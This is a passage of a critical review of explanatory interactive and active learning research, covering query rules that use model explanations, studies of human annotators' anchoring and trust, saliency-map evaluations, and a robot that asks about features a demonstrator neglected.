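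No annotators took part. In each round, a program selected five photographs and used the outlines as corrections. The researchers tried CAIPI with one, three or five counterexamples per photograph, made by inverting or otherwise distorting the background. They also tried the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty, both alone and with CAIPI. The penalty used explanations from either GradCAM or bounded logit attention (BLA), a module inside the network that learns which feature maps to use.

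The uncertain queries came from uncertainty sampling, and the confident ones were photographs that the network classified correctly with a probability above 0.9. The table shows the network's accuracy and how well its explanations matched the outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. Without corrections, accuracy was 74.6% and the match was 0.32.

| Correction | Accuracy, uncertain | Accuracy, confident | Match, uncertain | Match, confident |
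|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIPI, 1 copy | 75.4% | 72.9% | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| CAIPI, 3 copies | 72.0% | 64.4% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CAIPI, 5 copies | 71.2% | 66.1% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Penalty, GradCAM | 68.4% | 71.1% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Penalty, BLA | 69.9% | 72.4% | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Both, 1 copy, GradCAM | 70.0% | 73.3% | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Both, 1 copy, BLA | 71.6% | 74.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The researchers conclude that confident queries are more useful for explanatory interactive learning, the opposite of what is usual in active learning. Confident queries improved the match in all 11 comparisons, including four with three or five copies that are not shown in the table. They also gave higher accuracy in all eight comparisons that involved the penalty. But with CAIPI alone they lowered accuracy every time, so a developer using only CAIPI would have to choose between accuracy and better explanations.

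The differences in accuracy are weak evidence. The best result, 75.4% against 74.6% without corrections, amounts to about two photographs on the stated test set of 257. The difference may be only one photograph, because the test set may have had 118. Neither percentage is possible with 257 photographs, but 89 and 88 out of 118 round to them, and the published split into training, validation and test sets is missing 118 photographs.

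Accuracy is also a poor measure of success here, because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and probably share their biases. Test photographs in which the background was unrelated to the person's sex would have been more informative. The corrections also couldn't reduce the network's reliance on clothing, because the outlines include it.

The researchers report that errors became more evenly divided between men and women. With CAIPI, using five copies and confident queries, men's share of the errors rose from 46.2% to 48.0%. But the network also made more errors on both sexes. Misclassified men rose from 11.7% to 16.3% of the test photographs and misclassified women from 13.7% to 17.6%, leaving accuracy at only 66.1%.

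The penalty may have worked better with confident queries because it vanishes at a probability of 0.5. In a simple two-class model, a correction at a probability of 0.90 could initially be 64 times as strong as the same correction at 0.55. Nobody has tested whether this happened in the gender study. It can't be the whole explanation, because CAIPI has no such penalty, yet with five copies and uncertain queries its explanations matched the outlines less well than the uncorrected network's. A direct test would repeat the comparison with a penalty that applies only to the predicted class and so doesn't vanish at 0.5.

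The rule for confident queries is also hard to apply in practice, because it selects only correct predictions and so requires the right labels in advance. The researchers had those labels, but a model choosing from an unlabelled pool does not. It would have to query its confident predictions without knowing which were right. Some would be unknown unknowns, which are confident mistakes such as calling a husky in deep snow a wolf. The study excluded these mistakes, although they might well be the most valuable queries.

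### Scoring the explanation against an expert's outline

A model's confidence reveals little about whether its explanation is good. If experts have already marked the relevant part of each image, a program can compare the explanation with their marks. Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, built a query rule for medical images on this comparison. Its first ingredient is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

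H(x) = −Σ p_k · log p_k

Here *p_k* is the probability that the network gives class *k*. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and about 1.10 when it gives three classes equal probability. The second ingredient is the mismatch between the GradCAM heatmap *A* and the expert's outline *M*:

D(x) = 1 − 2·|A ∩ M| / (|A| + |M|)

The bars stand for area. If a heatmap covers 100 pixels, an outline covers 60 and they share 20, the mismatch is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. The program adds the two ingredients,

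score(x) = λ · H(x) + (1 − λ) · D(x)

and queries the images with the highest scores. A λ of 1 gives ordinary uncertainty sampling. The researchers used 0.5 for two of their datasets and 0.6 for the third. The invented images below show what happens at 0.5 with three classes.

| Image | Class probabilities | Entropy | Mismatch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, heatmap off the tumour | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
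| Uncertain, heatmap on the tumour | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Confident, heatmap off the tumour | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Confident, heatmap on the tumour | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Uddin and colleagues designed the rule mainly to catch images of the third kind, where the network may be right for the wrong reason. Uncertainty sampling would rank these images the same as the last kind. The new rule ranks them higher, but still below uncertain images whose heatmaps are in the right place. A completely confident prediction can score at most 0.5, however bad its explanation, so it is unlikely to be queried while the pool has many uncertain images.

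The researchers' own example illustrates this. They present a chest X-ray with a score of 1.019 as a confident prediction with a misplaced heatmap. Because the mismatch can't exceed 1, a score that high requires an entropy above 1.03. With three classes and natural logarithms, no class can then have a probability much above 0.51. The network was therefore very uncertain about this X-ray, and uncertainty sampling would probably have ranked it highly too. Reserving part of each batch for confident predictions with a large mismatch would select them more reliably.

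The experiments used three datasets, each with three classes: MRI scans of brain tumours, general chest X-rays and chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients. The network started with 150 labelled images and received 60 more in each of seven rounds. Its training objective also penalised the mismatch. With 570 images, it reached 77.2% accuracy on the MRI scans, 52.4% on the general chest X-rays and 52.7% on the COVID-19 X-rays. Random queries gave 58.0%, 45.5% and 38.3%, respectively.

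The query rule was compared only with random selection, so these results can't show whether the explanations contributed anything beyond ordinary uncertainty. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (Wang, Uddin and Santosh, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, compared the same rule with uncertainty alone, using 680 images. The last column shows how well the heatmaps overlapped the outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1.

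| Query rule | Accuracy, brain scans | Accuracy, chest X-rays | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.0% | 45.5% | 0.41 |
| Uncertainty only | 72.3% | 48.4% | 0.46 |
| Mismatch only | 71.6% | 49.7% | 0.59 |
| Both | 76.9% | 52.4% | 0.61 |

On the brain scans, uncertainty alone produced 14 of the 19 points of accuracy gained over random queries. Adding the mismatch raised accuracy by another four to five points on the scans and four on the X-rays. That is promising, but the combined rule's accuracy had a standard deviation of more than four points on both datasets, so the advantage needs confirming. Choosing by mismatch had a larger effect on the heatmaps, moving them considerably closer to the outlines, though a better heatmap doesn't prove that the network relies less on other parts of the image.

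The two papers report identical accuracies, to two decimal places, for both X-ray collections, although one describes 680 images chosen over four rounds and the other 570 chosen over seven. Such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, so at least one paper probably reports results from a different set-up than the one it describes.

The labels and outlines in these experiments came from existing datasets, not from doctors answering queries, and the rule needs an outline for every image in the pool before it can choose the first query. For a new collection, experts would have to outline thousands of images to choose which few hundred to label, and outlining usually takes longer than labeling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs existing outlines, and they recommend it for choosing training images from archives that experts have already annotated. In that setting it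 can reduce the amount of training data, but it saves the experts no work, so the paper's claim of a large reduction in annotation cost doesn't hold.

### Querying texts that the model can't justify

A query rule can avoid this requirement by using only the model's own explanations. *XAL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model to classify texts and write a short justification in English. The system then queries texts for which the model assigns a low probability to the justification.

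The model has an encoder, which reads the text and predicts the label, and a decoder, which writes the justification one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The score of a justification *e* for a text *x* is the average log probability of its *n* tokens:

p = (1/n) · Σ log P(e_t | x, earlier tokens)

The score is −0.4 if the decoder gives every token a probability of 0.67, and −1.6 if that probability is 0.20. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long justifications from scoring badly just because they are long.

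Someone has to supply justifications for training, and Luo and colleagues gave this job to ChatGPT. For each labelled text, they asked it to explain the correct label and then to explain the wrong labels as if they were correct. The decoder learns to write the first kind of justification. A ranking loss also penalises it whenever a justification for a wrong label, with score *p_r*, scores higher than the one for the correct label, with score *p₀*:

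Σ max(0, p_r − p₀)

After each round of training, the system scores every unlabelled text by combining its justification score *p_i* with the entropy *c_i* of its predicted label:

s_i = ⅓ · exp(−p_i) / Σ exp(−p_j) + ⅔ · exp(c_i) / Σ exp(c_j)

The sums run over the whole pool, so each fraction is a text's share of the pool's total, and the two are on the same scale. An invented pool of three texts with two possible labels shows how the formula can change which text is queried.

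| Text | Entropy | Justification score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain label, probable justification | 0.69 | −0.4 | 0.379 |
| Confident label, improbable justification | 0.10 | −1.6 | 0.383 |
| Confident label, probable justification | 0.10 | −0.4 | 0.238 |

Uncertainty sampling would query the first text. Using the combined score would narrowly select the second, where the model is confident in its label but not in any reason for it.

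Luo and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, with labels from existing datasets. Each run started with 100 randomly chosen texts and added 100 in each of four rounds. At 500 labels, the method had a higher F1 score on every task than nine other query rules, by 1.5 to 2.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. However, the models trained with the other rules did not receive ChatGPT's justifications, which could have improved the classifier regardless of which texts it queried. Three further versions help to separate the effect of the justifications from the effect of the choice of texts.

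| Task | Uncertainty, no justifications | Uncertainty, with justifications | Justification score only | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one text follows from another | 77.7 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 83.0 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 80.9 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 71.2 | 73.0 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| Stance of tweets about COVID-19 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
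| Agreement in climate debates | 57.3 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| Relevance of scientific documents | 62.6 | 66.2 | 62.4 | 66.9 |

Choosing texts by the justification score alone worked less well than choosing by uncertainty on four of the six tasks. The combined score did best on all six, beating uncertainty with justifications by an average of 1.9 points. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of texts matters as well as the extra training material.

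Their results at 100 labels make that doubtful. No query rule had chosen any texts by then, yet the full method already led the version with uncertainty queries by an average of 1.6 points. That lead must come from differences in training or from chance. Chance seems able to produce a gap this large. The versions in the last two columns differ only in how they choose queries, so they should have scored the same at 100 labels, but they were up to two points apart. The better choice of texts may therefore account for only a small part of the final advantage.

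It is also unclear what can be inferred about the classifier from an improbable justification. The encoder makes the prediction independently of the justification, so the decoder could generate "the reviewer liked the food" when the encoder had relied on an irrelevant word. A fluent but false justification gets a good score, which makes the system less likely to query the text. Luo and colleagues point out that one of the published examples pairs a correct label with a wrong reason.

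They checked the justifications by asking people to guess the predicted label from the justification alone. People were right for 94% to 100% of the 50 texts in each task. But many of the published justifications explicitly include the label, for instance that one sentence disagrees with the other, so people can guess it without any insight into the model. The test shows that the justifications agree with the predictions, which is much weaker than showing that they are faithful.

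Luo and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT with three doctoral students, who wrote labels and justifications for the restaurant reviews. They list the five resulting scores under five different tasks, although they say that the students worked on only one. The scores rise steadily from 62.1 to 71.6, much as ChatGPT's do between 100 and 500 labels, so they are probably all for the restaurant reviews, at those five numbers of labels. If so, the model reached 71.6 with the students' justifications, compared with 73.2 with ChatGPT's in a comparable run and 71.2 with uncertainty sampling and no justifications. The researchers suggest that the students wrote in inconsistent styles and departed from the original labelling scheme.

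No annotator saw or corrected the model's own justification in these experiments, so the method is active learning that uses explanations to choose queries, not explanatory active learning. A human annotator would also have to wait while the reviews were scored. Scoring about 7,000 reviews took 21 minutes per round on one graphics processor, compared with two minutes for uncertainty sampling.

### Using written explanations to find new examples

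The content of written explanations can also guide the choice of queries. In *Beyond Labels*, Yao, Jindal and colleagues (2023) designed a system for experts such as doctors, who often have to record reasons for their decisions. They tested it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither.

Their system computes each unlabelled sentence pair's average similarity to all the explanations annotators have written so far. It ranks the pairs by this average and picks queries at equal intervals down the list. With 9,000 pairs and nine queries per round, it picks roughly every thousandth pair, so the queries range from pairs that resemble the earlier explanations to pairs that don't. One model learns to write explanations from the annotators' examples. A second model predicts the label from both the sentences and the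 generated explanation, so it can make predictions without relying on the explanation.

The answers came from an existing dataset of labels and human-written explanations. Averaged over 80 runs, the system reached 55% accuracy after 180 queries and 72% after 450, compared with 33% for guessing. It consistently did better than a version that compared the sentences with earlier sentences instead of earlier explanations. This is fairly good evidence that the explanations helped to choose queries, because the two versions otherwise worked the same way.

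The system's own explanations were less impressive. Three people rated them without knowing their source, and said in 35 of 90 ratings that they would trust such a system with real decisions, compared with 78 of 90 for the human-written labels and explanations. A simpler model that wrote its label and explanation in one go received 21 such ratings. Its explanations were about as helpful for understanding the prediction, with 51 favourable ratings to the system's 48.

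Wang and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of NLI Models Using LLMs and Active Learning Algorithms*, developed the idea further and had a language model write the explanations. Their method first groups similar examples and queries typical ones from each group. Once it has enough labels, it switches to a score that combines uncertainty with novelty:

score = 1 − (p₁ − p₂) + H / log 3 + γ · N / 2

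*p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities of the two most likely labels, *H* is the entropy, and γ is the weight of novelty. The novelty *N* is 1 minus the similarity between the new text and the closest earlier explanation. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a highest similarity of 0.6, the terms are 0.80, 0.94 and 0.2γ.

After 450 queries the system's accuracy was about 82%, compared with 88% to 90% when it trained on at least ten times as many examples. Its accuracy was higher than with the other query rules in every round, again averaged over 80 runs with stored labels.

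Part of that advantage may depend on information that a real system would lack. In the first stage, the method represents each unlabelled example partly by its explanation, which the language model wrote using the correct label. The method can therefore group examples partly by labels that should still be unknown. Writing the explanations from predicted labels would avoid this problem but might give worse results. The second stage doesn't have the problem, because it compares new texts only with explanations of texts that already have labels.

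## What happens with human annotators

In most of the experiments so far, a program answered the queries from stored labels. A person reads the model's prediction and explanation before answering, and either could influence the answer. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled experiment that measured this influence. It is unrelated to Luo and colleagues' method of the same name. Participants could rate and comment on the explanations, but the model learned only from their labels. The experiment therefore tests how explanations affect annotators, not whether corrected explanations improve a model.

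### An income classifier and its 36 teachers

Ghai and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 36, with 12 in each of three groups. They read short profiles from a census survey, with details such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether each person described earned more than $80,000 a year. The first group saw only the profile, as in ordinary active learning. The second also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was right. The third did the same, but also saw and rated an explanation of the prediction.

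Everyone first practised on 20 profiles with the correct answers, and could consult a document showing how often people with each characteristic earned that much. The task was still hard. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, was right only 75% of the time.

The model was a logistic regression that chose its queries by uncertainty sampling and retrained after every label. Each person taught two versions of it in random order, answering 20 queries from each. The early version had been trained on two labelled profiles and was 50% to 55% accurate. For the late version, a program had also correctly answered 200 queries, after which further labels hardly improved the model.

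To explain a prediction, the system multiplied each feature's value by its weight and drew the five largest results as bars. Another bar showed the "base chance", a constant that was negative because most people earn less than $80,000. Suppose occupation adds 0.9, education 0.4 and age 0.3, the other features add nothing, and the base chance is −2.0. The total is −0.4, which gives a 0.40 probability of the higher income, so the model predicts the lower income although all three features point to the higher one. These explanations are faithful, apart from the features they leave out, because the model uses the same sum to make its prediction.

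| Stage | Annotators saw | Correct labels | Labels matching the model | Model's final accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Profile only | 66.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% | +13.7 points |
| Early | Prediction | 62.1% | 58.3% | 64.2% | +11.7 |
| Early | Prediction and explanation | 63.3% | 62.9% | 64.0% | +11.8 |
| Late | Profile only | 54.2% | 47.9% | 80.4% | +0.1 |
| Late | Prediction | 58.8% | 55.8% | 80.8% | +0.2 |
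| Late | Prediction and explanation | 55.0% | 60.0% | 80.3% | −0.2 |

Explanations did not make the model more accurate. The three groups did not differ significantly at either stage, although the early version improved much more than the late one. In the late stage, people labelled only 54% to 59% of the profiles correctly, where chance was 50%. Uncertainty sampling picks the profiles the model is least certain about, and once the model has learned the easy patterns, the remaining profiles are hard for people too.

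### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to drift towards an answer they have already seen. In the late stage, 47.9% of labels matched the model's prediction when annotators could not see it, and 60.0% matched when they saw it with an explanation. Anchoring does harm only when the model is wrong, so the important question is how many of the extra matches were mistakes.

The table allows a rough estimate, if the models in both groups were right about equally many of their queries. Let *a* be the extra matches with correct predictions and *b* the extra matches with wrong ones, both in percentage points. Then

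a + b = rise in matching labels

a − b = rise in correct labels

The two rises are 12.1 and 0.8 points in the late stage, and 7.9 and −3.4 points in the early stage, so *b* is about 5.7 at both stages. This means the average annotator accepted about one more wrong prediction in every 20 queries.

Explanations most affected people who had done badly in the practice round. They labelled less accurately and accepted more wrong predictions when they saw an explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. People who had done well labelled more accurately with explanations. Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help most where knowledge was lacking. But people need some idea of how much marriage should matter before they can tell that a long bar for "married" looks wrong.

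The size of the effect is very uncertain. Dividing 12 people into better and worse performers leaves about six in each half, and the researchers tested many such interactions. The p-value was 0.03 for the label accuracy interaction and 0.05 for the one on accepting wrong predictions. Anchoring did not measurably harm the model either, though 20 labels may be too few to show an effect.

### Trust, satisfaction and workload

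After each set of 20 queries, people answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5 about their trust in the model, their satisfaction with the task and the mental effort it took.

| Annotators saw | Trust, early | Trust, late | Satisfaction, early | Satisfaction, late | Workload, early | Workload, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 3.14 | 3.00 | 4.23 | 4.18 | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Prediction | 3.83 | 2.71 | 3.69 | 3.63 | 2.71 | 2.67 |
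| Prediction and explanation | 2.42 | 2.99 | 3.31 | 3.35 | 3.00 | 3.14 |

Only the group with explanations trusted the better model more. People who saw predictions alone trusted the poor model most, perhaps because they had little to object to without seeing its reasons. Trust in the late model was about the same with explanations as with profiles alone, so explanations helped by making people wary of a bad model. The 17 students Teso and Kersting questioned and the 106 people in the plant disease study also reacted more strongly to bad explanations than to good ones.

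This wariness could help annotators decide when to stop labelling. It mattered most for people who knew nothing about AI. They trusted the model very highly when they saw only profiles and much less when they saw explanations.

Ghai and colleagues tested six hypotheses, two of which failed outright. They had expected explanations to help people with less knowledge of the task more, and to make the work more satisfying. Satisfaction was lower with explanations, significantly so among people with a low need for cognition (those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking). The researchers had predicted that this group would have a worse experience.

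A third hypothesis, that explanations would increase workload, held only for people who knew something about AI, perhaps because they studied the explanations more carefully. But the group with explanations also had to rate each one and had an extra box for comments, so some of the added effort and dissatisfaction may come from the rating and commenting.

### What people wanted to correct

Nobody told the annotators what kind of comment to make about the explanations. They wrote 258 comments on 480 queries, and 142 of those comments contained usable feedback.

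| Kind of feedback | Comments |
|---|---|
| Give a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect | 28 |
| Rank one feature above another | 12 |
| Consider features in combination | 10 |
| Question how the bars lead to the prediction | 6 |
| Remark on how the explanations change | 5 |

CAIPI accepts only one kind of correction, that a feature is irrelevant. At most 28 of the 142 comments, about a fifth, could have been of that kind. Most people wanted to adjust a weight but didn't say by how much, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Such comments suit a ranking loss like the one in CALIMOCHO. Some people repeated the same complaint over several queries until the weight looked right.

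The comments were also far from complete. Comments about weights typically mentioned a single feature, and only one person named a feature that the explanation did not show. Still, explanations broadened what people thought about. People who saw only predictions wrote mainly about occupation, which the model did not always rely on. The base chance confused several people, one of whom objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000".

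People also rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones. When they rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its explanation higher if the model was right, which suggests that they had doubts about rejecting it. Among the predictions they accepted, their ratings did not differ between correct and wrong ones. Ghai and colleagues infer that people may be more inclined to reject an answer while seeing merit in its reasons than to accept an answer while criticising its reasons. If so, annotators may seldom use the "right for the wrong reasons" option that CAIPI depends on.

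### Does giving feedback change people's view of a model?

Correcting a model makes people look closely at its mistakes, which could lower their opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied this in three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. To keep the model's performance from affecting the results, they used systems that were always 80% accurate and never learned from feedback, though many participants believed otherwise.

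In the first experiment, 107 people checked boxes that a system had supposedly drawn around human faces, in three rounds of 30 pictures. Half of the conditions asked only whether the system was right, and the others also asked people to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. People who corrected boxes perceived a greater decline in the system than the others did. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust or in their estimates of the system's accuracy, although the p-value for the estimates was 0.050. The abstract's statement that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy fits the researchers' earlier study from 2020 better than these results.

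The other two experiments come closer to explanatory active learning. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each decision. The researchers had deliberately made it count "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history instead of computer science. One group of participants gave no feedback, a second corrected the classifier's decisions, and a third also corrected its explanations by choosing and ranking better words. The second experiment had 144 participants from Mechanical Turk, and the third had 94 students, who saw the passages in varying orders.

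| | Faces | Passages, online workers | Passages, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Judging or redrawing boxes | No feedback, decisions, explanations | No feedback, decisions, explanations |
| Effect of feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect on estimated accuracy | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy over the rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |

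Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. Correcting a box means fixing an obvious error, because the box either contains a face or it doesn't. Choosing the five words that best mark a passage as history is partly a matter of opinion, and it may feel to annotators more like teaching the system to think the way they do.

That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments don't isolate subjectivity, as the researchers acknowledge. The tasks also differ in that the text classifier gave reasons, while a box around a face explains very little. People in the group without feedback still reviewed every passage and rated the highlighted words. The main difference from the second group was that they were told their answers would not change the system, so the absence of an effect is less surprising.

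People thought the text classifier was getting better over the rounds, even in the group that gave no feedback, when it had not changed at all. An annotator's impression that the corrections are working is therefore poor evidence that they are.

### Saliency maps and people with machine-learning experience

People with more expertise might make better use of explanations. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and kept the answers of 42. Participants first compared two image classifiers, one trained to detect trains and buses and the other trained by mistake on cars, vans and trucks. They studied 32 examples, then chose the better classifier for various uses and for individual pictures. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a classifier's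 answer.

Some people saw no explanations. Others saw maps from GradCAM or from SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of a picture. They saw these maps either with the examples only or with both the examples and the test questions. The researchers also used simple rules to draw artificial "oracle" maps. In the first task, the difference between the two classifiers' oracle maps always revealed the answer.

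| Maps shown | Choosing a classifier | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the maps made a significant difference. Each row comes from only five to seven people, however, which is too few to show that saliency maps are useless. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the published margins of error, about ten points either way, because these appear to treat every answer as independent although each person gave 12 or 15. Even so, people chose wrongly about a quarter of the time with the oracle maps, which showed them the answer.

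What people wrote afterwards suggests why. In the blurring task, the classifier's prediction never changed for a picture in which it had found no train or bus. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, compared with three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps. People who had maps for every picture tended to interpret each one separately and may have missed the overall pattern. The oracle maps did help people describe one fault, a tendency to mistake cars for trains or buses. Five of the 12 people who saw these maps mentioned it, compared with one of the six without maps. Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models, but only the oracle maps in the first task did so.

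In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Unlike in the work described above, some of the classifiers relied on a planted confounder. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible confounders. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or predictions alone, and answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers for the faulty classifiers.

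| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people who were not warned less sure of a faulty classifier but did not lead them to reject it. Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. The scores came from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so someone has to suspect the confounder before TCAV can reveal it. The students in the husky experiment did much better at spotting the confounder, which was snow, but snow is easy to see and to recognise as a bad reason for a prediction.

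Saliency maps can also give false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues pasted hospital tags into X-rays and applied saliency methods to models that did not use the tags. The resulting maps still resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarity scores mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas two random images would score well below 0.1.

### Dermatologists who did not take part

Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023) simulated the expert feedback in *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback*. They used an existing collection of skin images with masks marking five features that doctors look for, such as streaks and globules, and combined these masks into one "correct explanation" per image. No dermatologist answered a query, so the study does not provide evidence about medical experts as annotators.

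Their training objective is a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − λ) · L_label + λ · L_explanation

The second loss measures the mismatch between the mask and the network's GradCAM map, which is first converted to black and white so that a doctor could correct it by switching pixels on or off. The overlap score in the table is the area that the map and mask share, divided by the area that either covers.

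| Feedback used in training | Average sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Labels and explanations | 0.70 | 0.127 |
| Explanations | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Adding explanations to the labels left sensitivity unchanged and improved the maps only slightly. The overlap between maps and masks was 0.127, which means that a map and a mask of equal area would share about 23% of that area, up from 18% with labels alone. The title also refers to increasing trust, but the study had no participants whose trust the researchers could measure. It is still unknown how doctors would correct such maps and how much they would agree with one another.

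### What a perfect simulated annotator leaves out

Most simulated annotators never make mistakes, but the people in the income experiment gave correct labels only about 60% of the time and usually criticised one feature. Simulations therefore show what a method can do with ideal corrections, but not how many queries it would need with people or whether it would still beat plain labelling.

A more realistic simulation would make a wrong label more likely when the model has just displayed it, at a rate measured in human annotators. Adding random mistakes would not be enough, because anchored mistakes favor the model's prediction. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 of 20 queries, and two annotators each label 14 correctly. The first makes three mistakes where the model is right and three where it is wrong, and so corrects seven of the model's errors. The second is anchored and makes one mistake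 where the model is right and five where it is wrong, and so corrects only five. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, whereas anchored ones keep reinforcing the model's errors.

The gap between simulated and human annotators depends heavily on the task. Guessing incomes is difficult even for someone who knows the data, while the laypeople who helped Bontempelli and colleagues rarely disagreed about whether a patch showed part of a bird. Simulations are probably a fair guide to such simple corrections, but they are much less reliable when annotators need expertise to tell a good reason from a bad one.

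### Remedies

Few remedies for these problems have supporting evidence from human annotators. Bontempelli and colleagues combined two remedies, an easy question and a vote among ten people, and the resulting corrections improved the network, but they did not test how much the vote contributed. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) also used voting, with five annotators judging each of 1,050 explanations from a model that estimates whether a shot in football will lead to a goal. A feature's score counted as wrong only if most of them said so. Voting removes individual slips but requires several times as many judgments, and it can't remove anchoring if everyone has seen the same prediction.

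Warning people about a suspected confounder and showing them concept scores worked in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, but only for confounders that somebody already suspects. Showing only the prediction may suit people with a low need for cognition, who reported less effort that way in the income experiment, but it also led to misplaced trust in the early model. In Im and colleagues' study, people scored best at choosing a classifier when they saw maps with the examples but not with the test questions. They scored 80.0%, compared with 48.9% for people who saw the same kind of map throughout. The two groups had only five and six people, so the result is at most a reason to test the approach again.

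Ghai and colleagues propose several other remedies that they did not test. A system could hide part of the explanation, start with simple explanations and add detail later, or choose queries whose explanations are easy to judge. It could also ask for the annotator's label before revealing the prediction. This last remedy would suit explanatory active learning well, since the annotator could label the example first and then correct the explanation. That prediction could not anchor the label, although the annotator might still correct only the features shown.

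## A robot that explains what it has not learned to value

Nearly all the models so far have been classifiers, whose explanations give reasons for a prediction. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies a similar exchange to a robot that is learning what a person wants. The robot names a feature of the task that it has learned too little about, and the person shows it what to do.

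### Learning goals from demonstrations

In reward learning, a robot infers from a person's behaviour how much each aspect of a task matters. It starts with a list of features, such as how upright it holds a cup and how far it stays from a laptop, and scores each possible path τ by

R(τ) = Σ θ_i · φ_i(τ)

Here *φ_i(τ)* is the amount of feature *i* along the path, and *θ_i* is the feature's weight, or importance. A person demonstrates the task a few times, often by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The robot looks for weights that give the demonstrated paths high scores compared with the alternatives and then follows whichever path scores highest.

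Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a path from which a robot could infer that it should stay close to a person, avoid a laptop, do both, or just move in curves.

Merker and colleagues focus on features that people neglect while demonstrating. Someone who is concentrating on keeping a coffee cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. Standard methods take this variation as evidence that the distance doesn't matter, but the person may care about it and have had too much else to think about. The researchers call such a feature underspecified, and they model it by adding a measure of attention, β:

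P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i · θ_i · φ_i(τ))

The person is more likely to demonstrate paths that score high on the features they attend to. Because β and θ appear only as a product, someone who doesn't care about the laptop (θ = 0) and someone who cares but isn't paying attention to it (β = 0) produce the same kind of demonstrations. More demonstrations given in the same way won't distinguish the two people.

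### From scattered demonstrations to a request

The method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, has seven steps:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task.
2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one from simulated people who attended to the feature and one from simulated people who ignored it.
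4. It finds the set of features that the person most probably neglected.
5. It puts their names into a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."
6. It requests further demonstrations that focus on those features.
7. It learns the weights again from all the demonstrations, using different attention values for the original and the requested ones.

Suppose the observed variation in laptop distance is six times as likely if the person ignored the laptop, and the variation in the cup's tilt is 20 times as likely if the person attended to the tilt. If the four combinations of attending to or ignoring each feature were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person ignored only the laptop is 120/147, or 82%, so the robot asks about the laptop.

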